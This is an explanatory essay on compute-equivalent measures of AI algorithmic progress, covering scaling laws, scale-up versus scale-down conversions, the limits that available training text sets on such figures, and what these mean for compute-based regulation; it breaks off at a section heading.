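# Compute-equivalent measures of AI progress when the implied training run could not happen, and what follows for compute-based regulation

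## Turning better algorithms into an amount of compute

Researchers who measure AI progress often express an improvement in method as an amount of computation, or "compute". If a new way of training a language model gives the result that the old way would have given with three times the compute, they call the improvement a threefold gain. This lets them compare improvements as different as a new network design and a model's use of a calculator, and it lets forecasters multiply progress in methods by growth in hardware. As the gains get larger, the conversion more often refers to a training run that nobody has carried out, and perhaps nobody could. This matters outside research because governments and AI companies have based rules on amounts of training compute.

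### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dataset used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. The model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Researchers call the average error the loss, and a lower loss is better.

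Post-training means all training after pre-training, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful answers. Developers can also improve a finished model without further training by wording the request differently, connecting the model to tools or writing software ("scaffolding") that organises its work over many steps. A post-training enhancement is any improvement made after pre-training, with or without more training.

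The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, not a speed, although hardware makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second. Nvidia's H100 chip performs around 10^15 operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10^22 in a year, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 more than three centuries at full speed.

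A short formula links compute to the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting operations. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is 6N per token and 6ND for the whole run. The count leaves out some smaller terms, including one that grows with the length of the passages the model handles. By this formula, training Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

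A fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance and arrived at a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule is only rough, since for a model with 280 billion parameters one of their methods recommended 7.1 trillion tokens and another recommended 20.1 trillion. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio is also best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Under this rule, parameters (N) and tokens (D) grow in proportion, so a budget k times larger calls for √k times as many of each.

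### From a scaling curve to a multiplier

Suppose a laboratory trains a series of ever larger models by one method and plots the loss of each against its training compute. The result is a scaling curve. Kaplan and colleagues found that such curves follow a power law over many orders of magnitude. In their fit the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 when the developer divides the budget well, so that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. They added that the curve has to flatten at some point before the loss reaches zero, and later fits include a constant that no amount of compute removes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, turned the Chinchilla fit around so that it gives the compute needed for a chosen loss L:

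C(L) = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

Under this formula, reaching a loss of 1.845 takes about 10^25 FLOP and reaching 1.821 takes about 3 × 10^25, so a difference of 0.024 in loss becomes a factor of three in compute. Converting performance into compute at this end of the curve therefore magnifies small differences, including measurement errors.

A better method gives a new curve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, drew the simplest picture of this in a 2026 newsletter post, in which the whole curve shifts left along the compute axis. A developer can then reach the old performance with less compute, or get better performance from the same compute. Because the axis is logarithmic, the size of the shift represents the ratio between the old and new amounts of compute, which is the multiplier.

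Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named it the compute-equivalent gain and gave a recipe. Measure the performance of a model that had training compute C and lacks the improvement. Measure the performance at the same C with the improvement. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the improvement would do equally well, and divide:

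compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues' method is to measure the performance of the two models at C and then estimate C′, and most of the difficulty with the concept lies in that estimate. The gain is also specific to the test used. They warn that a fivefold gain on a mathematics benchmark may not make the model as useful overall as five times the training compute would, because extra pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic.

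Effective compute follows by multiplication:

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × actual training compute

If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP on a training run, with a method that has a threefold gain over a stated reference method, the effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips performed 10^25 operations, and the other 2 × 10^25 belong to a hypothetical run by the reference method. At 20 tokens per parameter, the actual run would train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens of text, while the hypothetical run would train one of 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The effective compute figure therefore assumes about four trillion more tokens. That is a modest assumption for a threefold gain, but it grows with the multiplier.

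Economists use effective compute to convert better software into an equivalent amount of computation. In *GATE*, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) measure the quality of software in effective FLOP per FLOP. Their example is programs that solve logic problems. If today's solvers are 300 times better than those of the 1990s, one unit of computation today counts as 300 units of 1990s computation on that problem. They acknowledge that this approach leaves out the availability of data.

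### What Hernandez and Brown asked their readers to imagine

Effective compute is older than the term compute-equivalent gain. Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, defined it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by comparing the compute used to train the leading models of 2018 with the compute it would have taken to "scale up" the models of 2012 until they were equally capable. Scaling up meant more compute, more parameters to go with it, enough extra data to keep the larger model from overfitting (memorising its examples without learning anything general from them), and "some tuning, but nothing more clever than that".

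The definition thus requires imagining a developer with the methods of 2012, a budget that nobody had in 2012, and as much data as the enlarged model needs, since Hernandez and Brown set no limit on data. They first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer. Nobody had observed the scaled-up models of 2012 either, but researchers can estimate their performance by extending a scaling curve.

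With this definition they estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments had grown 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They got this figure by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in actual compute by a 25-fold gain in training efficiency. They were right to call this part of the work more speculative than the rest, because the definition is about scaling up old methods, whereas the factor of 25 came from experiments in which new methods matched an old result with less compute.

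### Scaling the new method down, scaling the old method up

A researcher can read the sliding curve in the Epoch AI post in two directions. The scale-down conversion gives the least compute the new method needs to match the old result, which anyone with enough compute can measure by training a model. The scale-up conversion gives the compute the old method would need to match the new result, which is usually more than any existing run has used.

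Hernandez and Brown's main experiment was a scale-down. They trained later networks on ImageNet, the collection of pictures used to train the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label 79.1 per cent of the time. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute to do as well. It made 22 times fewer passes through the pictures and used half as many operations on each pass. These figures were all measured, but they still depend on the experimenters' choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

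Later work applies the same procedure to language. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed for a given capability. They estimate that the compute needed to match the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 on budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. For each newer design or collection, they looked for the smallest budget at which it matched the older one's score on a set of fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text gave a 12-fold gain and the newer designs a 3.7-fold gain, so much of what this literature calls algorithmic progress may be progress in choosing and cleaning data.

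Scale-up conversions sometimes have evidence behind them, because a larger model of the old kind may already exist. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on such cases. Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, did better on some benchmarks than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and by their estimate took 20 times as much compute to train. They could conclude that the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20. To estimate how much more, a researcher has to extend the old method's curve past its largest real model.

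Hernandez and Brown recommended this kind of extension for runs too expensive to carry out. They guessed that a simple game-playing network from 2013, enlarged until it played Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo, might easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute. They wrote that other such comparisons would give an astronomical number without much meaning, and they advised looking at the whole curve in those cases.

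The two conversions can also disagree even when every measurement is perfect. Scaling up measures the gap between the two curves at the new method's performance, while scaling down measures it at the old method's. The gap is the same at every performance level only if the curves are parallel. Suppose an old method scores 50 on some test at 10^25 FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The table compares it with two hypothetical methods, one that scores 10 points higher at every scale and one that gains 20 points with each tenfold increase.

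| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | New method, parallel curve | New method, steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 10^26 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

At 10^25 FLOP both rivals score 60. The old method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach that score, so the scale-up conversion gives each rival a tenfold gain. The scale-down conversion starts from the old method's score of 50 at 10^25 FLOP and finds how much compute each rival needs to match it. The rival with the parallel curve needs 10^24 FLOP, again a tenfold gain, but the rival with the steeper curve needs about 3.2 × 10^24, a gain of only 3.2 times. The steeper rival's gain also grows with scale. At 10^24 FLOP it shows no improvement over the old method, but at 10^26 it scores 80, which the old method would need 10^28 FLOP to reach, a hundredfold gain.

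Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. A published multiplier is then the value of f at one amount of compute, and f has no value where one of the methods has stopped improving. Many estimates nevertheless assume that the multiplier is the same at every scale. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, treats capability as a straight line against the logarithm of compute and assumes that progress raises the line without changing its slope. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) calls an improvement scale-dependent if its gain changes with the size of the run. Epoch AI found that estimates of the pace of progress in image classification could differ by around a factor of ten depending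 on whether the performance target was easy or hard.

Compute-equivalent measures became relevant to policy because lawmakers and companies wrote rules that count FLOP, such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold, while the capability a developer can get from each FLOP keeps changing. If methods become three times as efficient and the old and new scaling curves are parallel, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10^24 and falls below the threshold. A developer who uses just under 10^25 FLOP gets capability that once took nearly 3 × 10^25. Developers can also improve a model after training, when its training FLOP count is already fixed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore suggests that regulators could add a safety buffer for future post-training enhancements and measure it in "equivalent pre-training compute", which would make a scale-up conversion part of the rule.

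## Two views of what the converted number means

A safety buffer measured in "equivalent pre-training compute" would refer to pre-training that nobody has done and that, at large multipliers, perhaps nobody could do. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. On one view, effective compute is an index that puts many kinds of improvement on a single scale, whether or not the implied training run is possible. On the other view, the definition should be taken literally, so the number describes nothing once no amount of training with the old methods would give the new result. Few people hold either view without qualification, and some of the researchers who have listed the concept's faults in the most detail still use it.

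### The case for an index

Forecasters want a common unit so that they can add progress in methods to their estimates of how fast spending on chips is growing and how fast chips are getting cheaper. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, describes how Ajeya Cotra did this in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and counted better algorithms as extra compute. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from "physical FLOP", the operations that chips will perform, and adjusts for better algorithms to get "effective FLOP".

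The unit also allows comparisons between unlike things. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tests several algorithmic improvements on a small version of GPT-2 and gives each one a compute-equivalent gain. It compares these gains with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that leading AI companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10.

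*GATE*, the economic model, extends the scale to computation that happens after training. Erdil and colleagues assume that giving a finished model more compute for each task can substitute for a larger training run:

equivalent training compute = C × ι^(1/m)

Here C is the effective compute used in training, ι is the factor by which compute per task increases, and m is between 1 and 2. If m is 2, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP and given 100 times as much compute per task counts as a model trained with 10^31 FLOP. They limit this exchange because most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and use. Past that limit, further gains require a larger training run.

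They acknowledge that a single index leaves out several factors. Effective compute doesn't account for training steps that must happen in sequence, however many chips a developer owns. They cite an estimate that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The measure also doesn't account for how savings vary with scale, although an innovation might halve the compute for a model with 10^5 parameters and cut it tenfold for one with 10^15. The index treats a way to do existing AI tasks with less compute the same as a breakthrough that makes a new task possible. They also say that leaving out the supply of data could make the model's forecasts of automation too early.

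Erdil and colleagues keep the index mainly because nobody understands the relation between cost savings and new capabilities well enough to model them separately. They add that few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software, and that AI companies use the concept in their planning. The last point is weak support, since a company can adopt a flawed measure. They have a better argument in a historical example. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the machines then used for computer vision. Moore's law would close such a gap by about 2016, which they consider remarkably accurate. But Moravec was counting real operations, so his success supports forecasting from compute but is little evidence for the software adjustment.

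In some forecasts the implied training run drops out altogether. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the equation

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute, A is the multiplier for better algorithms, and Y is the "time horizon", the length of software task that AI agents complete with 50 per cent reliability. They make "no assumptions on F except differentiability" at this stage. They then assume that progress in algorithms depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, so that in the long run the growth rate of A is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Substituting this into the equation removes A and leaves a simple rule:

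future growth in Y = (past growth in Y ÷ past growth in compute) × future growth in compute

With OpenAI's projections of its spending, the rule predicts month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its past rate. This result doesn't require estimating A or asking whether a run of A × C operations could take place. It does require F to be a power law, which Whitfill and colleagues infer from the steady growth of both quantities since 2019. Writing A × C in the first equation also means assuming that better algorithms multiply compute by the same factor in small and large runs.

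Other forecasts use multipliers too large to read literally. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median estimate of six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient after that point before reaching its limits. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training budget a million times larger requires 1,000 times as much text, and one 10^16 times larger requires 100 million times as much. Neither forecast depends on anyone collecting that much. Davidson and Houlden read their range as 6 to 16 years of progress, since effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Redwood Research converts each tenfold gain into three times as many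 copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and more able by about 1.2 standard deviations among human professionals. It also expresses the whole estimate as five years of progress at the current rate. Used this way, effective compute is an intermediate step between an assumption about research and a conclusion about abilities.

### Objections from Byrnes and Nesov

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the single number mixes things that do not belong together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides progress in language models into five kinds. Byrnes warns that he is not an expert on the subject and has never trained a language model, so his figures are rough guesses.

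| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models; networks that use only some of their parameters for each token | Very large for the Transformer, then perhaps tenfold in total since 2018 |
| Handling longer texts | Ways to reduce the memory that long inputs take up | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
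| Tuning to particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Substantial, but with a ceiling |
| Data | Text by paid experts, AI-written text, distillation from larger models | Important, but of unknown size for training |
| Changes "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'" | Training on human feedback, reasoning training, multimodality, tools | None given |

Byrnes gives little argument for the last category. Multimodality, the ability to handle images or sound as well as text, belongs there because a model with no way to take in a photograph would not gain one from reading more text. The case for reasoning training is less clear. A reader of the post objected that it and training on human feedback both belong under efficiency, because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. The same reader also wrote that reasoning training had made possible advanced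 mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both statements can be true only if the multiplier has a value for tasks that a larger model could do without the training, and is undefined for tasks that no model of any size could do without it.

In his reply, Byrnes made a narrower claim than his heading suggests. He thought these changes could not explain two well-known estimates of fast progress, one by Epoch AI and one by Amodei, because Epoch AI had measured how well models predict text and Amodei did not seem to be talking about post-training. He did not deny that the changes matter. He also does not object to multiplying unlike gains when the target is an old result. The small model nanochat matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests for about one 600th of the cost, and Byrnes suggests breaking this down into 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning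 algorithms, 2.5-fold better tuning and 8-fold better data. These factors are guesses, but they multiply to 600 and describe the difference between two models that exist.

He is more worried about counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them cuts the share of their capacity that it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60. Calling this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, and multiplying it by the full growth in compute, would overstate the company's progress, because the usable share is the same as before the purchase. Such double counting would make the index invalid, even though an impossible training run would not.

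Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, objects to multiplying the gains. He gives the example of a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. If the farm began with equal numbers of each, its total output of fruit has risen tenfold, not a thousandfold. Nesov thinks most progress in algorithms is like this, because a method helps with whatever developers are trying to improve at the time. A few years later, it may not work in the largest models or may help only with tests that no longer matter, while cheaper computation remains useful.

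He also argues that many multipliers would fail in a much larger run. Some rely on a stock of very good data that is too small for a larger model, and others boost a particular skill that a larger model would have anyway. He guesses that only about 1.5-fold a year would hold across many orders of magnitude, which comes to 11-fold over six years. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI newsletter post about sliding curves, puts total software progress at around tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. His central figure comes to a millionfold over the same six years. Ho includes data and post-training in his estimate, which accounts for some of the difference, and he too finds a millionfold gain from algorithms alone hard to believe.

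Not every gain fades in this way. The Transformer still beats the older designs it replaced, and Nesov counts networks that use only some of their parameters for each token as a lasting improvement. But he notes in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that such networks need several times as much text per active parameter to make the best use of their compute. His objection applies most strongly to chains of gains over many years, and less to a comparison between two neighbouring generations of models.

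### What an index needs

Familiar measures can be meaningful even when the comparison behind them could not happen. Rating a ship's engine at 100,000 horsepower does not require that 100,000 horses could power the ship, because one horsepower is about 746 watts and engineers can measure watts without a horse. Effective compute has no such independent unit. Its value depends entirely on what the reference method would do, so if the reference method could never do it, no other quantity defines the value. The nearest equivalent to watts would be a direct measure of capability, but a researcher who had a good one might simply report that.

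A price index is a closer comparison. Statisticians can compare the cost of living today with that of 1960, although no shop in 1960 sold a smartphone. One way is to compare each year with the year before, using goods on sale in both, and multiply the results. Researchers could calculate effective compute in the same way, by comparing each method with the one just before it at a scale where both work. Every training run in the chain would then be possible, even if the final figure came to many millions. That figure would no longer mean that the oldest method could match the newest with that many times the compute, just as a price index does not measure what a smartphone would have cost in 1960.

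Price indices can also handle Nesov's farm, by weighting each good by its share of spending. With equal weights, the three harvests give a tenfold rise. An index of AI progress would need similar weights for different abilities, but there is no agreed set. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* acknowledges that the choice of benchmark for such calculations is somewhat arbitrary and can affect the result. The lack of agreed weights seems a more serious weakness in the index view than the impossible training run, because it applies even when the run is possible.

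Defenders of the index could make a weaker claim, that it only has to rank improvements in a stable order. That would be enough for a laboratory choosing between two methods, but the forecasts above also depend on the size of the gains, because they multiply gains together and extrapolate their growth. Even the order can change with the scale of the training run, if one method has a steeper scaling curve than the other.

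### Forecasters and regulators

A forecaster can tolerate much of this. Whitfill and colleagues use a rule that depends only on growth rates, so overstating compute by the same factor in every year doesn't change the result. A forecaster can also publish a wide range or correct the result by hand. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in effect assumes that data improves as fast as algorithms do. One of its authors moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for data shortages that the model leaves out.

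A regulator has to decide about one model from one company, and the company may dispute the decision. Suppose a law set a threshold of 10^25 effective FLOP, and a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^24 actual FLOP. If a general knowledge test gave a multiplier of 2, the model would count as 6 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold, but if a mathematics test gave a multiplier of 5, it would count as 1.5 × 10^25 and fall above it. The law would have to name the test, the reference method and the scale of the comparison, and the developer would have reason to dispute each one. Actual training compute raises none of these questions, since an inspector can work it out from the hardware and the length of the run.

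A regulator can still apply a compute threshold when the conversion has no finite value, because they only need to know which side of the threshold a model is on. If no amount of old-style training could match a new model, the new model is above any threshold. However, this holds only for the test used in the comparison. A tiny language model with a calculator might multiply long numbers better than any model without one, but no sensible rule would treat it as the most dangerous system for that reason.

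### Where the disagreement is factual

Part of the dispute is about what people want the number for, and no experiment will settle that. The rest depends on three questions of fact. One is whether the old method would run out of text before it could match the new result. If it would, larger models trained on the same text would approach a loss floor, and the conversion might have no finite answer. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around the end of this decade.

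The index and the literal quantity can differ if multipliers change with scale. If multipliers stay constant, a chain of small comparisons gives the same total as one direct comparison, so the two are the same number.

The remaining question is whether more pre-training could ever match what post-training adds. Nesov wrote in 2025 that reasoning training might mostly bring out abilities the pre-trained model already had. In that case, a larger pre-trained model could plausibly catch up, and the multiplier would be finite. If reasoning training instead creates abilities that no amount of text prediction would produce, no finite multiplier exists.

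## When the implied training run needs more text than exists

An old method can match a new result only if there is enough text to train it on. Researchers have estimated how much text exists, and scaling laws show roughly how much a training run of a given size needs. Together, these give a limit on training compute. A compute-equivalent figure above that limit refers to a run that no developer could carry out in the usual way, however many chips they had.

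### How much compute the text can support

At 20 tokens per parameter (N = D/20), the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, becomes

C ≈ 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

Epoch AI estimates the effective stock of human-written public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. One pass through 300 trillion tokens would support a model of 15 trillion parameters and a training run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 270 times as large as a run of 10^26 FLOP. If a developer kept its runs at 10^26 FLOP while its methods improved tenfold a year, the equivalent run with today's methods would need the whole stock after about 2.4 years. With threefold yearly improvement, it would take about five years.

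The largest runs have already used up some of this room. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations to train. The limit is 27 times that, a gap that would close in 1.4 years at the tenfold rate or three years at the threefold rate, and sooner if the runs themselves keep growing.

Compute rises with the square of the amount of text used. Epoch AI's interval for the stock of text spans a factor of 10, so the corresponding interval for compute spans a factor of 100, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

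The 20 in the formula is uncertain too. With r tokens per parameter the limit is 6D²/r, so 60 tokens per parameter would lower it to 9 × 10^27 FLOP and 240 would lower it to about 2.3 × 10^27. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original guidance held up under changes to the analysis. But the experiments behind that guidance were far smaller than the runs considered here, and *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, a forum post, calculates how much the ratio could change with scale. Laboratories estimate an exponent b such that the best number of training tokens grows as C^b. If b is 0.5, the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. At 4 × 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek's measurement of 0.47 implies 12 tokens per parameter, the Llama 3 report's 0.53 implies 41, and the 0.59 suggested by a plot from the company Imbue implies about 154. The post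 adds that the exact ratio may matter less in larger runs, because the loss seems to change more slowly around the optimum.

*Slowdown After 2028* puts the best ratio at 240 training tokens per active parameter for a network that uses about one parameter in 32 for each token. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, only about four times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, would need 400 trillion tokens.

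### Where the 300 trillion comes from

Epoch AI's figure comes from a paper by its own researchers, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised). The paper starts from the size of Google's index, which it puts at about 250 billion web pages. An average page has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that includes the uncertainty about each value gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

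They first reduced this raw total because much of the web is repetitive or badly written. In one experiment they cite, models did best when the researchers discarded half of a text collection that had already been filtered in the usual ways. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They then multiplied the result by no more than five, because a developer can train on the same text several times.

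So the 300 trillion tokens already include repeated reading, and treating them as read once is an inaccurate simplification. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, about 100 trillion distinct tokens are available. Training on those once would support only 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about three times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. How much further training compute could scale depends on how much a model gains from seeing the same text again.

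Disclosed datasets are still smaller than this. *Slowdown After 2028* cites 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025. An independent estimate, Educating Silicon's *how much llm training data is there in the limit* (2024), is lower than Epoch AI's. It gives perhaps 40 to 90 trillion tokens for English alone, with more web crawling and some harder-to-reach sources.

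Much more text is private. Educating Silicon estimates that stored instant messages amount to 650 trillion tokens and stored email to 1,200 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues think developers are unlikely to use much of this kind of data, because using it would gravely violate privacy and competing companies hold separate parts of it. They project that adding about 2,000 trillion tokens from social media and messaging apps would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

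### Ordinary, inflated and undefined conversions

A developer who runs out of text can still make the model larger, which Epoch AI calls undertraining. To see how far this goes, one needs a law that separates the effect of model size from the effect of data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* fitted one to its experiments:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that no model could remove, because even an ideal model could not always predict the next word. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters, and B/D^β the loss added by having too little text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

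With D fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the last term is 0.036. As the model grows, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches 1.726. The old method cannot get below this loss floor with any number of chips.

Suppose a new method reaches one of the losses below in an actual run of 10^27 FLOP. The table compares what the old method would need with unlimited text and with 300 trillion tokens. In both cases the developer chooses the combination of model size and data that reaches the target loss with the least compute.

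| Loss to match | Compute with unlimited text | Text that run would use | Compute with 300 trillion tokens | Compute-equivalent gain, unlimited text | Compute-equivalent gain, 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.76 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 250 trillion | 1.8 × 10^27 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.74 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 820 trillion | 2.6 × 10^28 | 16 | 26 |
| 1.73 | 6.9 × 10^28 | 1,800 trillion | 1.2 × 10^30 | 69 | 1,200 |
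| 1.72 | 4.5 × 10^29 | 5,100 trillion | No solution | 450 | No value |

At a loss of 1.76, the conversion is ordinary because there is enough text for the run that needs the least compute. At 1.74 and 1.73, it is inflated because the developer has to make up for missing text with a larger model than would otherwise make sense. The figure is still finite, but part of it reflects the shortage of text. At 1.72, the conversion is undefined.

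An improvement of just 0.01 in loss takes the gain from an inflated 1,200 to undefined. The gain grows without bound as the loss approaches the floor from above, so a gain of several thousand in this region would mainly show that the old method was close to its limit.

Many inflated runs would also be impossible for other reasons. Matching a loss of 1.73 would require a model with 670 trillion parameters. In a 2024 study of limits on power, chips, data and latency, Epoch AI estimated that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The run in the table would need six times as much compute.

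### How far the boundaries move with better constants

The published constants were poor estimates. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 245 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and fitted the same formula to 240 of them. They found that the original paper had rounded the constants too much and that its fitting program had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

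With the new constants, the lowest loss reachable with 300 trillion tokens is 1.828. Every loss in the table is below the new E, so no amount of text would be enough to reach any of them. The standard error of E is 0.03, three times the gap between neighbouring rows of the table at losses of 1.74 and below. The loss values therefore can't be taken as predictions about real models.

The boundaries make more sense as amounts of compute, since E then drops out of the calculation. The table below gives two boundaries for each set of constants, both expressed as the compute the old method would need with unlimited text. The conversion is inflated between the two boundaries and undefined at or above the upper one. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) fitted the formula to another collection of web text, and its constants provide a further check.

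| Constants | Inflated above (FLOP) | Undefined from (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| Published, unrounded | 4.2 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^29 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^30 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.9 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^30 |

The refit moves both boundaries up by more than a factor of ten. The later values deserve more weight. Besiroglu and colleagues note that the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a run of Chinchilla's size, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 and its other two methods supported that choice. At the lower boundary in the table, the rounded constants imply about 210 tokens per parameter, so the text runs out at less compute. At that point, the constants of Muennighoff and colleagues imply 20 tokens per parameter, and those of Besiroglu and colleagues imply 14. Both later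 sets give boundaries close to the 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP from the simple formula.

In every row the upper boundary is 50 to 60 times the lower one. The exact ratio is

(1 + β/α)^(1/α + 1/β)

and it does not contain D. More text would move both boundaries up without changing the ratio between them. With 100 trillion tokens in place of 300 trillion, for example, the refit gives boundaries of about 4 × 10^27 and 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI's own toy model of undertraining, which also holds the dataset at 300 trillion tokens, levels off after the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute. The formula gives slightly less, about 1.7. At tenfold progress a year, then, a conversion would go from ordinary to undefined in less than two years.

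The formula is least reliable for models trained on few tokens per parameter. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out had the fewest, below 0.4, and some of them had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models trained with similar compute. The run that matches a loss of 1.73 in the first table has 0.45 tokens per parameter. If a real model that size did as badly as those five, the old method would not reach a loss of 1.73 either.

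The formula also applies the same penalty for too little text to every model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and found that the penalty grew with model size. This makes undertraining less useful than the formula implies. For a developer who only makes the model larger, the finite figures in the inflated range are therefore probably too low, and the conversion probably becomes undefined sooner than the upper boundary suggests.

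### Reading the same text again

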